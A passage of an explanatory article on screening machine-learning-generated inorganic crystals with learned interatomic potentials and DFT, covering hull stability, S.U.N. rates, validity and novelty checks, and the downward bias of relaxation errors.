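# Checking machine-learning-proposed materials with first-principles calculations: how surrogate screening can mislead

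## How a proposed crystal is screened before a quantum calculation

Computational materials discovery uses calculations to search for solids that nobody has made yet but that would be stable if made. Most of the work concerns inorganic crystals, such as the oxides in battery cathodes. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Matbench Discovery* that laboratories have tested about a hundred thousand combinations of elements and that simulations have covered about ten million. Simple rules of charge and bonding allow more than ten billion four-element compounds.

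The standard way to check a hypothetical crystal without making it is density-functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method for computing a crystal's energy. DFT is much slower than the programs that propose crystals. In *MatterGen*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2023) generated a million crystals with a single model, far more than anyone would check with DFT. Research groups therefore use a surrogate, a machine-learning model that quickly predicts what DFT would compute. They run DFT only on the crystals that the surrogate rates well, so its mistakes affect which crystals they check.

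### Where the proposals come from

The unit cell of a crystal is the smallest box of atoms that repeats in all three directions. A complete description of a crystal lists the lengths of the cell's three edges, the angles between them, and the element and position of each atom inside. Every method of proposing crystals fills in these entries.

The oldest method is element substitution, which replaces one element in a known crystal with a chemically similar one and keeps the arrangement of atoms. Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, chose replacements using probabilities derived from a database of experimental structures. For example, replacing calcium with strontium turns CaTiO₃ into SrTiO₃, and then replacing oxygen with sulfur gives SrTiS₃. The paper also tests a cruder method, which picks elements and one of 1,783 catalogued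 structure types at random and keeps the result if the ionic charges can cancel. Manganese, iron and sulfur can occupy the spinel structure in six ways, but the charges can cancel only in Mn₂FeS₄ and Fe₂MnS₄. Both methods can produce new compositions but not new arrangements of atoms.

Generative models learn from data how atoms are arranged in crystals. In a diffusion model such as MatterGen, training starts from real crystals and corrupts them step by step: the atoms drift towards random positions, masks replace the elements, and the cell drifts towards a cube of average density. A neural network learns to undo each step. The model then generates a crystal by starting from a random cell and applying the network repeatedly. Flow-matching models are closely related. Their network learns a velocity for every atom and for the cell, and following these velocities turns a random arrangement into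 a plausible crystal. *Generative models for crystalline materials* (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2025) gives a few hundred steps per crystal for flow models and hundreds to thousands for diffusion models. *GEM-x* (2026) is a recent flow model.

Language models can write a crystal as text, token by token, in the plain file format crystallographers already use to list cell dimensions and atomic positions. Some groups combine language models with flow models. In FlowLLM, a language model drafts a whole crystal, and a flow model then adjusts the atomic positions and the cell without changing the elements. *Lang2Str* (2026) also pairs the two kinds of model.

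None of these models computes a crystal's energy while generating it. They produce crystals that resemble their training data, which consists mostly of known stable or nearly stable compounds, but this resemblance is only weak evidence that a new crystal is stable.

### What density-functional theory computes, and what it costs

DFT takes the positions of the atomic nuclei and calculates the lowest energy the electrons can have around them, along with the force on each atom. It works with the electron density, a single function of position, because the wavefunction of all the electrons in a solid is too large to compute. One part of the energy has no known exact formula, so every calculation approximates it. Szymanski and Bartel used the PBE approximation, a common choice for screening.

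A newly proposed crystal is usually not at an energy minimum, so calculating its energy once is not enough. The calculation has to find where the atoms would settle, a process called relaxation. It computes the forces, moves the atoms and the cell slightly along them, and repeats until the forces have almost vanished. Each move needs a new electronic calculation, and these take most of the time.

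The time a DFT calculation takes depends heavily on the system. *Universal Fragment Descriptors for Predicting Electronic Properties of Inorganic Crystals* (2016) gives about 1,170 CPU-hours for a cell of about 50 atoms, or 37 hours on a 32-core machine. For molecules on catalyst surfaces, *Open Catalyst Experiments 2024 (OCx24)* (2024) gives roughly 24 hours for a DFT relaxation and as little as five seconds for a learned model. For crystals made of molecules, *FastCSP* (2025) reports that a DFT step uses on average about 5,600 times as many CPU-core-hours as a learned-model step uses GPU-hours, with a median of 3,000. A GPU-hour costs more than a core-hour, so the saving in money is smaller. Many inorganic cells have fewer than 20 atoms and run faster than these examples, but the gap between DFT and a learned model is still several orders of magnitude. *AI-Assisted Rapid Crystal Structure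 Generation Towards a Target Local Environment* (2025) reports relaxing a thousand generated crystals with a learned model in 5 to 20 minutes on one 96-core processor, or about a second each.

According to figures cited by Riebesell and colleagues, quantum calculations use up to 45% of core hours on Archer2, a British national supercomputer, and over 70% of the materials-science allocation at NERSC, an American computing centre.

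### When a crystal counts as stable

An energy on its own says little about whether a crystal will survive. The first comparison is with the pure elements. Formation energy is the energy of a compound minus the energy of the same atoms as pure elements, divided by the number of atoms. The Materials Project, a large open database of DFT results, uses barium titanate as its example:

$$E_f(\mathrm{BaTiO_3}) = \frac{E(\mathrm{BaTiO_3}) - \mu_{\mathrm{Ba}} - \mu_{\mathrm{Ti}} - 3\mu_{\mathrm{O}}}{5}$$

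Each μ is the energy per atom of a pure element, and 5 is the number of atoms in the formula. Energies are in electronvolts (eV) per atom. A negative value means the compound has a lower energy than its elements.

Many crystals with negative formation energies are still unstable, because formation energy compares a crystal only with its pure elements. Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025), in *LEMAT-GENBENCH*, give the example of Na₂Cl, which would lower its energy by separating into ordinary salt (NaCl) and metallic sodium. A stability test therefore has to compare the crystal's energy with that of every other phase, or mixture of phases, that the same atoms could form.

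The convex hull does this comparison for all compositions at once. Each known phase is a point on a plot, with composition on the horizontal axis and formation energy per atom on the vertical axis. The hull is the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the points, from one pure element to the other. Phases that touch the hull are stable, and a straight stretch between two of them gives the energy of a mixture of the two. A crystal's hull distance, or energy above hull, is its height above the hull in eV/atom.

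Take two elements A and B, both at 0 by definition, and one known compound AB at −1.00 eV/atom. Someone proposes A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB, which has two atoms, plus two atoms of pure A. The AB part contributes 2 × (−1.00) eV and the pure A contributes nothing, so the mixture has −2.00 eV spread over four atoms. The hull at A₃B is therefore −0.50 eV/atom. Now suppose that DFT and a surrogate give slightly different energies for the candidate:

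| Method | Formation energy of A₃B (eV/atom) | Hull at A₃B (eV/atom) | Hull distance (eV/atom) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFT | −0.46 | −0.50 | +0.04 |
| Surrogate | −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.02 |

DFT predicts that A₃B would release energy by decomposing into AB and A, while the surrogate predicts that it is a new stable compound. The surrogate's error is 0.06 eV/atom, about 13% of the formation energy. This would be too small to notice on a plot of predicted against calculated formation energies, which typically spans several eV. But stability depends on a small difference between larger energies, and the full error carries over into that difference.

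(A negative hull distance looks odd at first, since nothing can lie below a string pulled under every point. Screeners leave the candidate out when they draw the hull, so a new stable phase shows up below the old string.)

A crystal is called stable if its hull distance is zero or less, and metastable if the distance is above zero but within a stated limit, usually 0.1 eV/atom. Metni and colleagues note that nearly all observed bulk inorganic solids lie on the hull or within about 0.1 eV/atom of it, but that the right limit varies from one chemical system to another. In the strict physical sense, a crystal is metastable if an energy barrier keeps it from turning into something lower in energy, and diamond is the usual example. Betala and colleagues point out that a crystal can have a small hull distance and still sit on a saddle point, with no barrier. Hull distances also come from energies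 at absolute zero, and the Materials Project's *Glossary of Terms* notes that hulls usually have no temperature axis.

With a limit of 0.1 eV/atom, the surrogate's prediction for A₃B counts as a success, because both the predicted −0.02 and the calculated +0.04 are below the limit. Under the stricter definition, the same prediction is a false positive. Two papers may therefore quote very different success rates partly because they define stability differently.

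### The S.U.N. rate

The usual score for a generator is the S.U.N. rate, the share of its crystals that are stable, unique (no duplicate in the same batch) and novel (absent from a reference database). Zeni and colleagues introduced this score with MatterGen. The journal version of that work, *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, reports that MatterGen's rate is more than twice that of earlier models.

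Zeni and colleagues counted any crystal within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull as stable. This choice does a lot of work. In their DFT calculations on 1,024 generated crystals, 75% fell within 0.1 eV/atom of their largest reference hull and only 3% fell below zero. Szymanski and Bartel made the stricter choice. They took 500 novel crystals from each of several methods, ran DFT on all of them with no surrogate in between, and required a hull distance of zero or less:

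| Method | Share of novel crystals that are stable under DFT |
| --- | --- |
| Element substitution | 9.2% |
| MatterGen (diffusion) | 3.0% |
| CrystaLLM (language model) | 2.4% |
| Random filling of known structure types | 1.4% |

Earlier work reported a S.U.N. rate of about 38% for MatterGen, and Szymanski and Bartel attribute most of the difference from their own result to the definition of stable. They also used a version of MatterGen trained on a smaller dataset, and its rate rose to 5.4% with a larger one. Substitution does much better here, but it does so by staying close to known compounds. Up to 8.2% of the generated crystals had an arrangement of atoms that matched no known structure type, but none of those was stable.

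Some papers now report results at both limits. In *DynaCrys* (2026), the older generator DiffCSP++ has S.U.N. rates of 7.7% at a limit of zero and 38% at 0.1 eV/atom. The rate that counts both stable and metastable crystals is often called mSUN. *SinAE* (2026) defines it that way, while Betala and colleagues use M.S.U.N. for crystals strictly between 0 and 0.1 eV/atom, excluding stable ones. *Topology-Stratified Materials Discovery with A Flow-Based Generative Model* (2026) notes that the score also depends on the energy model, the relaxation settings, the program that matches structures and the novelty database, so it reports separate stable, unique and novel rates where it can.

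At a 3% yield, a laboratory runs about 33 DFT relaxations for every stable new crystal it finds, and surrogate screening is meant to reduce that number.

### Why surrogates had to learn forces

Several of the neural networks that researchers built for screening crystals predicted formation energy from a structure in one step. Such a network converts the crystal into an embedding, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers, and its last layers compute the energy from that list. Similar crystals tend to get similar embeddings, so researchers also use embeddings to compare crystals and to find others like a given one.

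Developers trained one-shot predictors on relaxed crystals, so the predictors were accurate only for relaxed crystals, and a newly proposed crystal isn't relaxed. Relaxing it took a DFT calculation, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. Riebesell and colleagues call any pipeline that depends on this step circular. If the unrelaxed structure was used instead, the prediction was for a geometry the crystal wouldn't keep. A partial fix was to train on randomly distorted copies of each relaxed crystal, all labelled with the relaxed energy, in the hope that the network would predict that energy for any nearby structure.

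Learned potentials, also called machine-learned interatomic potentials (MLIPs), removed the problem because they predict the energy and forces for any arrangement of atoms, relaxed or not. They can therefore run the relaxation themselves, using the same loop as DFT but with much less computation per step. As Riebesell and colleagues recount, researchers at first mostly built such potentials to study particular known materials. Each new system needed its own training data, which made the potentials impractical for broad searches. Large DFT databases later let researchers train universal potentials, which cover about 90 elements. Every DFT relaxation produces intermediate geometries with their energies and forces, and one widely used set drawn from the Materials Project has about 1.6 million such snapshots from 146,000 crystals. CHGNet and MACE are two of the potentials trained on it. In the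 Matbench Discovery comparison, potentials outperformed models trained on energies alone.

### The screening sequence

Details vary between groups, but most campaigns follow the same order.

| Step | Takes in | Passes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propose | Known crystals, or a model trained on them | Thousands of candidate unit cells |
| Filter | Candidate unit cells | Cells with sensible distances, densities and charges |
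| Relax | A cell away from its energy minimum | A nearby geometry at the surrogate's minimum, and its predicted energy |
| Compare with known phases | The relaxed geometry and energy, plus a database | A hull distance, and a verdict on novelty |
| Rank | Hull distances, embeddings, predicted properties | A shortlist that fits the DFT budget |
| Calculate with DFT | The shortlist | DFT geometries, energies and hull distances |

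The number of crystals proposed depends on how good the proposal method is. When Zeni and colleagues searched chemical systems of five elements, they generated 10,240 crystals with MatterGen, about 70,000 by substitution and 600,000 by random structure search. They used the same learned potential to relax and filter all three sets before any DFT.

Filtering comes early because it takes almost no compute. Betala and colleagues, for example, discard any cell in which two atoms are closer than 0.7 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), along with cells whose density is implausible or whose charges cannot balance.

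The learned potential is used mainly for relaxation. Szymanski and Bartel relaxed each candidate with CHGNet until the forces fell below 0.1 eV per ångström, a looser threshold than the 0.03 they used for DFT, and got an energy within seconds. The candidate A₃B gets its value of −0.52 in this step. That value may be wrong because the potential settled on the wrong geometry, assigned the wrong energy to the geometry it found, or both.

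Comparing a candidate with known phases gives its hull distance and shows whether it is new. The novelty check usually uses a program that tests whether two structures match within set tolerances. If the database lacks a competing phase, candidates look more stable than they are. Szymanski and Bartel built the hull from both the Materials Project entries and their generated candidates. This is sensible, but a wrong prediction for one candidate can then cause a stable one to be rejected. Suppose the surrogate wrongly puts A₃B on the hull at −0.52, and another candidate, A₂B, has a correctly predicted energy of −0.675. The true hull at A₂B's composition is −0.667, so A₂B is stable. The false A₃B lowers the hull there to −0.68, so the screen rejects A₂B.

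When more candidates survive than the DFT budget allows, researchers can rank them, most simply by predicted hull distance. If they need a particular property, a second surrogate can predict it. Szymanski and Bartel, looking for stiff materials, kept only crystals with a predicted bulk modulus (resistance to compression) above 200 gigapascals. *Crys-JEPA* (2026) proposes screening generated crystals with embeddings, on the reasoning that a crystal whose formation energy is comparable to that of training crystals in the same chemical system is probably stable too.

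DFT is the last step. In the protocol that *SinAE* follows, CHGNet relaxes each crystal, DFT relaxes it again from CHGNet's geometry, and the final DFT energy determines the hull distance. Starting closer to a minimum should also shorten the DFT relaxation, so the surrogate can save time even on the candidates it passes. A faster variant skips the second relaxation and computes a single DFT energy at the surrogate's geometry, which corrects the surrogate's energy but doesn't check its geometry. *Open Catalyst Experiments 2024 (OCx24)* did this for the five lowest-energy arrangements of each molecule on each surface.

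For A₃B, DFT corrects the surrogate's energy from −0.52 to −0.46, which moves the supposed new compound from 0.02 below the hull to 0.04 above it. This error wastes one DFT calculation, but the calculation reveals it. If the surrogate had instead predicted an energy 0.06 too high for a crystal that DFT would place just below the hull, the screen would have dropped the crystal before the DFT step, and the error would have gone undetected.

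## Checks that a generated crystal is valid, new and not a duplicate

The first filters in a screen run before any energy calculation, and they too can reject a good crystal without anyone noticing. They can also pass a malformed crystal, or a known one that is then counted as a discovery.

### Geometry and charge

Most papers on generative models use two geometric limits, and *FamilySpace* (2026) and *CrystalREPA* (2026) still apply both. LeMat-GenBench, the benchmark that Betala and colleagues built, has more limits and tighter ones:

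| Property | Common rule | LeMat-GenBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closest pair of atoms | at least 0.5 Å | more than 0.7 Å |
| Cell volume | at least 0.1 Å³ | no separate limit |
| Mass density | no limit | 0.01 to 25 g/cm³ |
| Atoms per Å³ | no limit | 0.00001 to 0.5 |
| Cell edges | no limit | 1 to 100 Å |
| Cell angles | no limit | between 0° and 180° |
| Space group | no check | software must be able to find one |

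The common rule is very loose. It passes a cell with two iron atoms 0.6 Å apart, although neighbouring atoms in iron metal sit about 2.5 Å apart and even the shortest chemical bond, in the hydrogen molecule, is about 0.74 Å long. It also allows one atom in a cell of 0.1 Å³, which would be more than fifty times as densely packed as diamond. The LeMat-GenBench limits are still wide, with a density ceiling above the density of osmium, the densest element.

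A space group is the set of symmetry operations that leave a crystal unchanged. Every crystal belongs to one of 230 space groups, so checking that software can assign one mostly catches cells the software can't process. When Betala and colleagues tightened the tolerance on atomic positions from 0.5 Å to 0.00001 Å, the diversity of space groups among crystals from the generator DiffCSP fell from 0.40 to 0.01, but the share of valid crystals barely changed. Many of those crystals were nearly symmetrical, with atoms slightly out of place. *deCIFer* (2025), in which a language model writes whole crystal files, uses a stricter check that requires the space group stated in the file to match the one computed from the atoms.

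The charge rule causes most of the wrong rejections. It gives each atom an oxidation state, the charge the atom would carry if every bond were fully ionic, and requires the states to add up to zero. Most papers use a program called SMACT, which tries the known states of each element and also requires the elements that attract electrons most strongly to take the negative ones. Some real compounds fail this test. In magnetite, Fe₃O₄, one iron atom in three is +2 and the others are +3, which balances four oxygens at −2. A rule that gives all the iron atoms the same state rejects magnetite because that state would have to be +8/3. Alloys have no ions to balance, so *FamilySpace* and *Crystalite* (2026) exempt them and single elements from the rule.

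To measure the damage, Betala and colleagues ran SMACT on five random samples of 1,000 crystals from LeMat-Bulk, a merged database of about five million DFT-calculated structures. It accepted only 82.7%. They then wrote a more forgiving rule with four steps:

1. If the crystal is metallic, it passes.
2. Otherwise a program tries to infer the oxidation states from the geometry.
3. If that fails, as it often does for badly relaxed cells, the rule looks for any balanced combination of states on record in LeMat-Bulk or in the ICSD, the main database of experimental inorganic structures.
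4. As a last resort it tries every state ever reported for each element, and requires the more electronegative elements to tend towards the lower states.

This rule accepted 94.3% of the same samples. Some of the gain arises because the rule takes its oxidation states partly from the database that supplied the samples. The false-positive rate of about 1% that Betala and colleagues report is the share of crystals that SMACT accepts and the new rule rejects. Measuring false positives would require a set of impossible compositions, but the samples came only from a database.

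SMACT's 17% rejection rate on LeMat-Bulk also doesn't apply to observed compounds, since nobody has made most of the crystals in that dataset. In a separate sample of Materials Project crystals marked as experimental, only 2.9% failed the new charge rule. The crystals that SMACT wrongly rejected were mainly rare-earth compounds, compounds of metalloids such as boron, and compounds of elements with several oxidation states.

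### What a pass is worth

Betala and colleagues ran their checks on samples from databases as well as on the output of generators. They also relaxed each valid crystal with three learned potentials, and recorded how far the atoms moved and how far the crystal lay from the hull according to those potentials:

| Source of crystals | Pass all rules | Mean atomic displacement | Within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull |
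| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Materials Project, experimental | 96.9% | 0.20 Å | 65.4% |
| Random filling of known structure types | 97.0% | 0.81 Å | 15.9% |
| MatterGen | 95.7% | 0.39 Å | 36.5% |
| Crystal-GFN | 51.7% | 1.87 Å | 0% |
| LLaMat3-CIF | 15.4% | 1.01 Å | 2.3% |

A low pass rate on the validity checks exposes a broken generator. LLaMat3-CIF, a language model, put atoms too close together in 83% of its cells. A high pass rate means much less, because randomly filled structures pass as often as crystals that chemists have made. The random set used only charge-balanced formulas, so it was bound to do well on the charge rule. Relaxation clearly separates the random structures from the crystals that chemists have made.

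Vasylenko, Ottomano and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing physics-informed generative models for targeting structural novelty*, looked for cheap filters that would reject more. They left out charge balance altogether, on the grounds that it suits only ionic materials. Their bonding filter starts from the ICSD. For each pair of elements i and j, it collects the distances r that occur in known crystals into a probability distribution P, and turns that into a penalty:

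$$U_{ij}(r) = -k_B T \ln P_{ij}(r)$$

A distance that is rare in known crystals gets a high penalty. The crystal's score is the mean penalty over all its pairs of atoms, and the filter discards crystals that score above the 95th percentile of the ICSD, so it would also discard about 5% of the known crystals. One generated BiS structure had no two atoms within 1 Å of each other, so it passed the distance rule, but it failed this filter because its bismuth and sulfur spacings were unlike any in the ICSD.

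The packing filter adds up the volumes of the atoms, treated as spheres of standard radius, and divides by the volume of the cell. It keeps ratios between 0.55 and 0.85, because stable crystals in the training data cluster around 0.7. It would therefore remove porous materials unless someone widened the window. A third filter removes compositions that already occur in the training data. Applied separately to batches of 10,000 structures, the filters removed these shares:

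| Filter | Random placement of atoms | DiffCSP | MatterGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atoms closer than 0.5 Å | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Unusual bonding distances | 94.9% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Packing too loose or too tight | 88.8% | 38.2% | 32.6% |
| Composition already in training data | 9.4% | 26.4% | 34.8% |

Vasylenko and colleagues report that the bonding filter removed an average of about 24% of structures across all models. Their per-model figures give that average only if the random batch is included; the average for the twelve trained models alone is about 18%. Their other averages are 26% for known compositions and 18% for packing, with the packing figure calculated only from structures that had already passed the bonding filter.

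These filters clearly reject nonsensical structures better than a distance cutoff does, but it is less clear whether they select stable ones. For the group's own generator, PIGEN, 42% of structures passed these filters plus a fourth, which keeps crystals whose atoms have unusually varied surroundings. Only 8.7% of all structures both passed and lay within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull under DFT, so about four in five of those that passed were further away. The fourth filter favours unusual crystals, which tend to be less stable, so this result isn't a clean test of the other three.

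"Valid" can thus mean several things. A crystal is valid by rule if it passes checks like these, and valid by surrogate if a learned potential can relax it to near-zero forces without moving the atoms far. Validity by DFT depends on which calculation converged. In their main tests, Vasylenko and colleagues used DFT only to compute a single energy at CHGNet's geometry, and such a calculation can converge even when the geometry is far from any DFT minimum. The full DFT relaxation in *SinAE* is a much harder test.

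Papers apply validity checks differently. *FamilySpace* applies its 0.5 Å rule after relaxing each crystal with a learned potential. A generated cell with overlapping atoms can therefore pass if relaxation moves them apart, so the validity rate depends on both the generator and the potential. *Crystalite* reports validity but doesn't require it when counting unique and novel crystals.

### How a program decides that two crystals are the same

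One crystal can have endlessly many descriptions, because any repeating box that fills space will do as its cell. Comparing coordinates directly would therefore miss most duplicates. Nearly all groups use StructureMatcher, part of the open-source Python library pymatgen, which works in four steps:

1. It compares the compositions. If they differ, it reports no match and stops.
2. It reduces each crystal to its smallest possible cell.
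3. It looks for ways to line up the two cells, by default letting edge lengths differ by up to 20% and angles by up to 5°.
4. It lays one set of atoms over the other, measures how far apart the paired atoms are, and divides by the typical spacing between atoms (the cube root of the volume per atom). It reports a match if the result is below 0.3.

In a crystal with 15 Å³ per atom, the typical spacing is about 2.5 Å, so paired atoms can be about 0.74 Å apart and still match. Researchers who test whether a model can reproduce a known crystal from its formula usually loosen this tolerance to 0.5 of the typical spacing. That allows 1.2 Å, more than half the length of a typical metal–oxygen bond.

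Martirossyan, Egg and colleagues (2025) show in *All that structure matches does not glitter* how much the count of distinct structures depends on these tolerances. They examined carbon-24, a standard training set of 10,153 pure-carbon structures, and searched for the tolerance at which each pair starts to match. Many pairs still matched at tiny tolerances, which means they were the same crystal in different cells. With the cutoffs set to catch only those pairs, 4,250 distinct structures remained. At the loose settings, only 3–4% of the set, or 300 to 400 structures, would count as distinct.

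The matcher also merged 80 pairs of mirror-image crystals, because by default it allows reflections. Mirror images have the same energy, so merging them does no harm in a search for stable crystals, but it would matter for properties that depend on handedness.

Carbon-24 is an extreme case because every structure has the same composition, so step 1 never applies. In ordinary generated sets, step 1 settles most comparisons. Negishi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling*, compared full matching with a check of composition alone, using 10,000 crystals from each of seven generators. The two uniqueness rates never differed by more than 12 percentage points. So a "novel" crystal is usually one with a new formula. For example, the matcher counts zinc oxide and gallium nitride as different crystals even when their atoms are arranged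 the same way.

Crystal A can also match B, and B can match C, while A and C are just too far apart to match. The number of unique crystals can therefore depend on their order in the list. If a program counts a crystal as unique when it matches nothing earlier in the list, it finds one unique crystal in the order A, B, C and two in the order A, C, B. The effect is small in practice, since shuffling 10,000 crystals from one generator moved the uniqueness rate only between 99.40% and 99.47%. Sample size matters more. Duplicates become more likely as the batch grows, so uniqueness rates from batches of 1,000 and 10,000 aren't comparable.

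### New compared with what

Novelty also depends on the reference database. Betala and colleagues found that 83.1% of MatterGen's crystals were novel when checked against MP-20, a set of about 45,000 small-cell Materials Project structures that many generators train on, but 70.5% were novel when checked against LeMat-Bulk. LeMat-Bulk has five million structures but is still incomplete. The check against it labeled as novel 21.5% of a sample from AFLOW, an older database that LeMat-Bulk doesn't draw on directly, and 3.7% of the experimental Materials Project crystals, although all of these crystals were already on record. A known compound whose atoms share sites at random can also be mistaken for a new one, because generators propose only ordered cells.

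A missing entry makes a known crystal look new, whereas element substitution can produce a new crystal with a known arrangement of atoms. Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, measured how often this happens. They took 10,000 crystals from each of five generators trained on MP-20, removed those that failed SMACT, relaxed the rest with a learned potential, and kept those within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull. For each crystal without an exact match in the training set, they found up to six training crystals with a similar cell or the same symmetry, preferring those with chemically similar elements. They swapped in the generated crystal's elements, relaxed the result, and ran the matcher again.

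Depending on the generator, 8–30% of the crystals were duplicates of training structures, and another 60–80% were substitution variants, meaning they could have come from swapping elements in a training crystal. Only 8–19% were neither. Substitution variants made up 76–88% of the crystals that a standard novelty check would pass. The result held when Negishi and Walsh made the matching tolerances up to four times stricter.

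Substitution variants can still be useful. Chemists have found many real compounds by substitution, and 88% of the crystals in MP-20's own held-out test set were substitution variants too. But the result undercuts the claim that generators reach arrangements that substitution can't. MatterGen did best overall, with 19% unmatched, but none of its cubic crystals were unmatched, even though the training set covers under 5% of the cubic arrangements that symmetry allows. The unmatched share also overstates how much is structurally new, because some unmatched crystals were simple edits. One was a training crystal with a nickel atom removed, and another was two training crystals stacked together.

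*Retaining intermediate element identities enables longer training to improve crystal discovery* (2026) adds a second novelty rate to account for substitution. Under this measure, a crystal counts as new only if no training crystal has the same combination of space group and symmetry-equivalent sites. This excludes simple element swaps, but a small shift in the atoms can change the computed space group and make an old arrangement look new, as Negishi, Park and colleagues point out.

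A finding of novelty also applies only to the geometry that the generator proposed. Vasylenko and colleagues took two PIGEN crystals, LiNb₇N₈ and Rb₂Er₄O₇, that lay within 0.05 eV/atom of the hull and matched no structure type in the ICSD. They then searched thousands of alternative arrangements for each composition, using CHGNet for the relaxations and DFT for the final energies. The search found arrangements that were lower in energy by 0.214 and 0.158 eV/atom respectively, and both compositions ended up stable. The lower-energy arrangement of Rb₂Er₄O₇ was also absent from the ICSD, but that of LiNb₇N₈ had a known structure type, that of W₂C.

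## Errors that appear when a learned potential relaxes a crystal

A learned potential relaxes the crystals that pass the first filters. Good potentials now make fairly small errors in the energy of a fixed arrangement of atoms. Letting the atoms move often doubles the error and tends to make crystals look more stable than they are.

### How a potential learns, and how it relaxes a crystal

A learned potential treats a crystal's energy as a sum of contributions, one per atom. Each contribution depends on which atoms lie nearby and where. The force on an atom is the slope of the total energy as that atom moves:

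$$E = \sum_i E_i, \qquad \mathbf{f}_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{r}_i}$$

Stress is the corresponding slope when the cell stretches or shears. Training adjusts the network's parameters to shrink the mismatch with DFT in all three quantities at once:

$$L = w_E\,(\Delta E)^2 + w_f\,\langle(\Delta f)^2\rangle + w_\sigma\,\langle(\Delta\sigma)^2\rangle$$

The weights *w* set how much each mismatch counts. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) used 0.1 for energy, 100 for forces and 0.1 for stress when they adapted CHGNet to one material. Forces are also the most plentiful data. One DFT calculation on a ten-atom cell gives one energy, six stress components and thirty force components.

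Many potentials are trained on MPtrj, the 1.6 million Materials Project snapshots described earlier. These snapshots come from DFT relaxations, which mostly stay near an energy minimum, so most of the forces in the set are small.

A trained potential relaxes a crystal with the same loop as DFT, moving the atoms along the forces and adjusting the cell to relieve the stress. In *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) stopped the loop when the largest force fell below 0.05 eV/Å, or after 500 steps. Their optimiser, FIRE, speeds the atoms up while they move with the forces and halts them when they move against the forces.

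No DFT calculation enters this loop, so any flaw in the potential's energies also affects where the atoms end up.

### Why the error leans one way

DFT assigns an energy to every possible geometry of a crystal, which makes a kind of landscape, and the potential has an approximate copy of it. Suppose DFT has already relaxed a crystal to the geometry $x_D$, and the loop starts from there. The nearest low point in the potential's landscape is usually at a slightly different geometry, $x_P$. The total error in the final energy then splits into two parts:

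$$E_P(x_P) - E_D(x_D) = \underbrace{E_P(x_D) - E_D(x_D)}_{\text{either sign}} + \underbrace{E_P(x_P) - E_P(x_D)}_{\text{zero or negative}}$$

The second part can't be positive, because relaxation only lowers the potential's own energy. In the A₃B example, the potential might give −0.47 eV/atom at the DFT geometry, an error of only 0.01, and then reach −0.52 by moving the atoms. Averaging over many crystals doesn't cancel this part of the error, because it always has the same sign. Real candidates start from a generator's geometry, but the second part still can't be positive if both relaxations end in the same valley.

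The energy drop during relaxation depends mostly on how loosely the atoms are held. Near a minimum, the energy is roughly quadratic in displacement. If the potential predicts a leftover force *f* at the DFT geometry, and the stiffness in that direction is *k*, the atoms move by *f*/*k* and the energy falls by *f*²/(2*k*). Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, measured leftover forces at about 1.45 million DFT minima from the AFLOW database. For eight of the twelve potentials they compared in detail, the largest force in the median crystal was 0.040 to 0.052 eV/Å. With a force of 0.05 eV/Å and a stiffness of 5 eV/Å², roughly that of a chemical bond, the energy falls by a negligible 0.00025 eV. With a stiffness of 0.05 eV/Å², as for a weakly held layer, it falls by 0.025 eV and the atoms move 1 Å. Most crystals should therefore barely change, while a minority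 should fall much further in energy.

A DFT energy computed at the potential's relaxed geometry has the opposite bias. That geometry isn't the DFT minimum, so the energy is too high, and a single DFT calculation there, without further relaxation, makes the crystal look less stable than it is. In *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization*, Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) use the difference between this energy and the energy at the DFT minimum to judge how close the potential's minimum lies to the DFT one.

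The inequality also assumes that the forces are the negative gradient of the energy. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) assesses potentials that instead learn the forces as a separate output. These potentials run faster, but moving atoms along the predicted forces may not lower the predicted energy.

### Nine potentials on 150,000 known crystals

To test the effect, Nong and colleagues took about 153,000 crystals from the Materials Project, all already relaxed with DFT, and computed each one's energy with nine potentials in three ways: without moving anything, after relaxing the atoms in a fixed cell, and after relaxing the atoms and the cell together. They repeated this for three choices of unit cell, for a total of over 12 million calculations. They measured each crystal's distance from a hull built with the same potential's energies. The conditions favoured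 the potentials, since 93% of the crystals were in MPtrj and six of the nine potentials were trained on MPtrj alone.

They also sorted the crystals by a measure they call the symmetry degree of freedom, which counts how much room a crystal's symmetry leaves for relaxation:

$$f = f_{\text{lattice}} + \frac{\sum f_{\text{sites}}}{N_{\text{sites}}}$$

The lattice term is the number of cell edges and angles that can vary independently, from one for a cubic cell to six for a cell with no constraints. Each distinct atomic site contributes zero if symmetry fixes the atom at a point, one if the atom can move along a line, two if it can move in a plane and three if it can move freely. These contributions are averaged over the sites. In the room-temperature form of CaTiO₃, the three cell edges can vary but the angles are fixed at 90°, so the lattice term is 3. Titanium is fixed, calcium and one kind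 of oxygen can each move in a plane, and the other kind of oxygen can move freely, so the site average is (0 + 2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.75 and the total is 4.75. In the idealised cubic form, symmetry fixes every atom and the total is 1.

A high value therefore means *low* symmetry, which is easy to misread in the paper's tables. Nong and colleagues drew the line at 5, which puts about half the crystals on each side. The table gives the mean absolute error in hull distance, in meV/atom (1 meV is 0.001 eV):

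| Potential | Nothing moved | Atoms relaxed | Atoms and cell relaxed | Higher-symmetry crystals, before → after full relaxation | Lower-symmetry crystals, before → after full relaxation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORB-MPtrj | 12 | 26 | 27 | 11 → 14 | 12 → 41 |
| eSEN-MPtrj | 13 | 31 | 33 | 12 → 17 | 13 → 52 |
| SevenNet | 18 | 39 | 42 | 18 → 25 | 19 → 61 |
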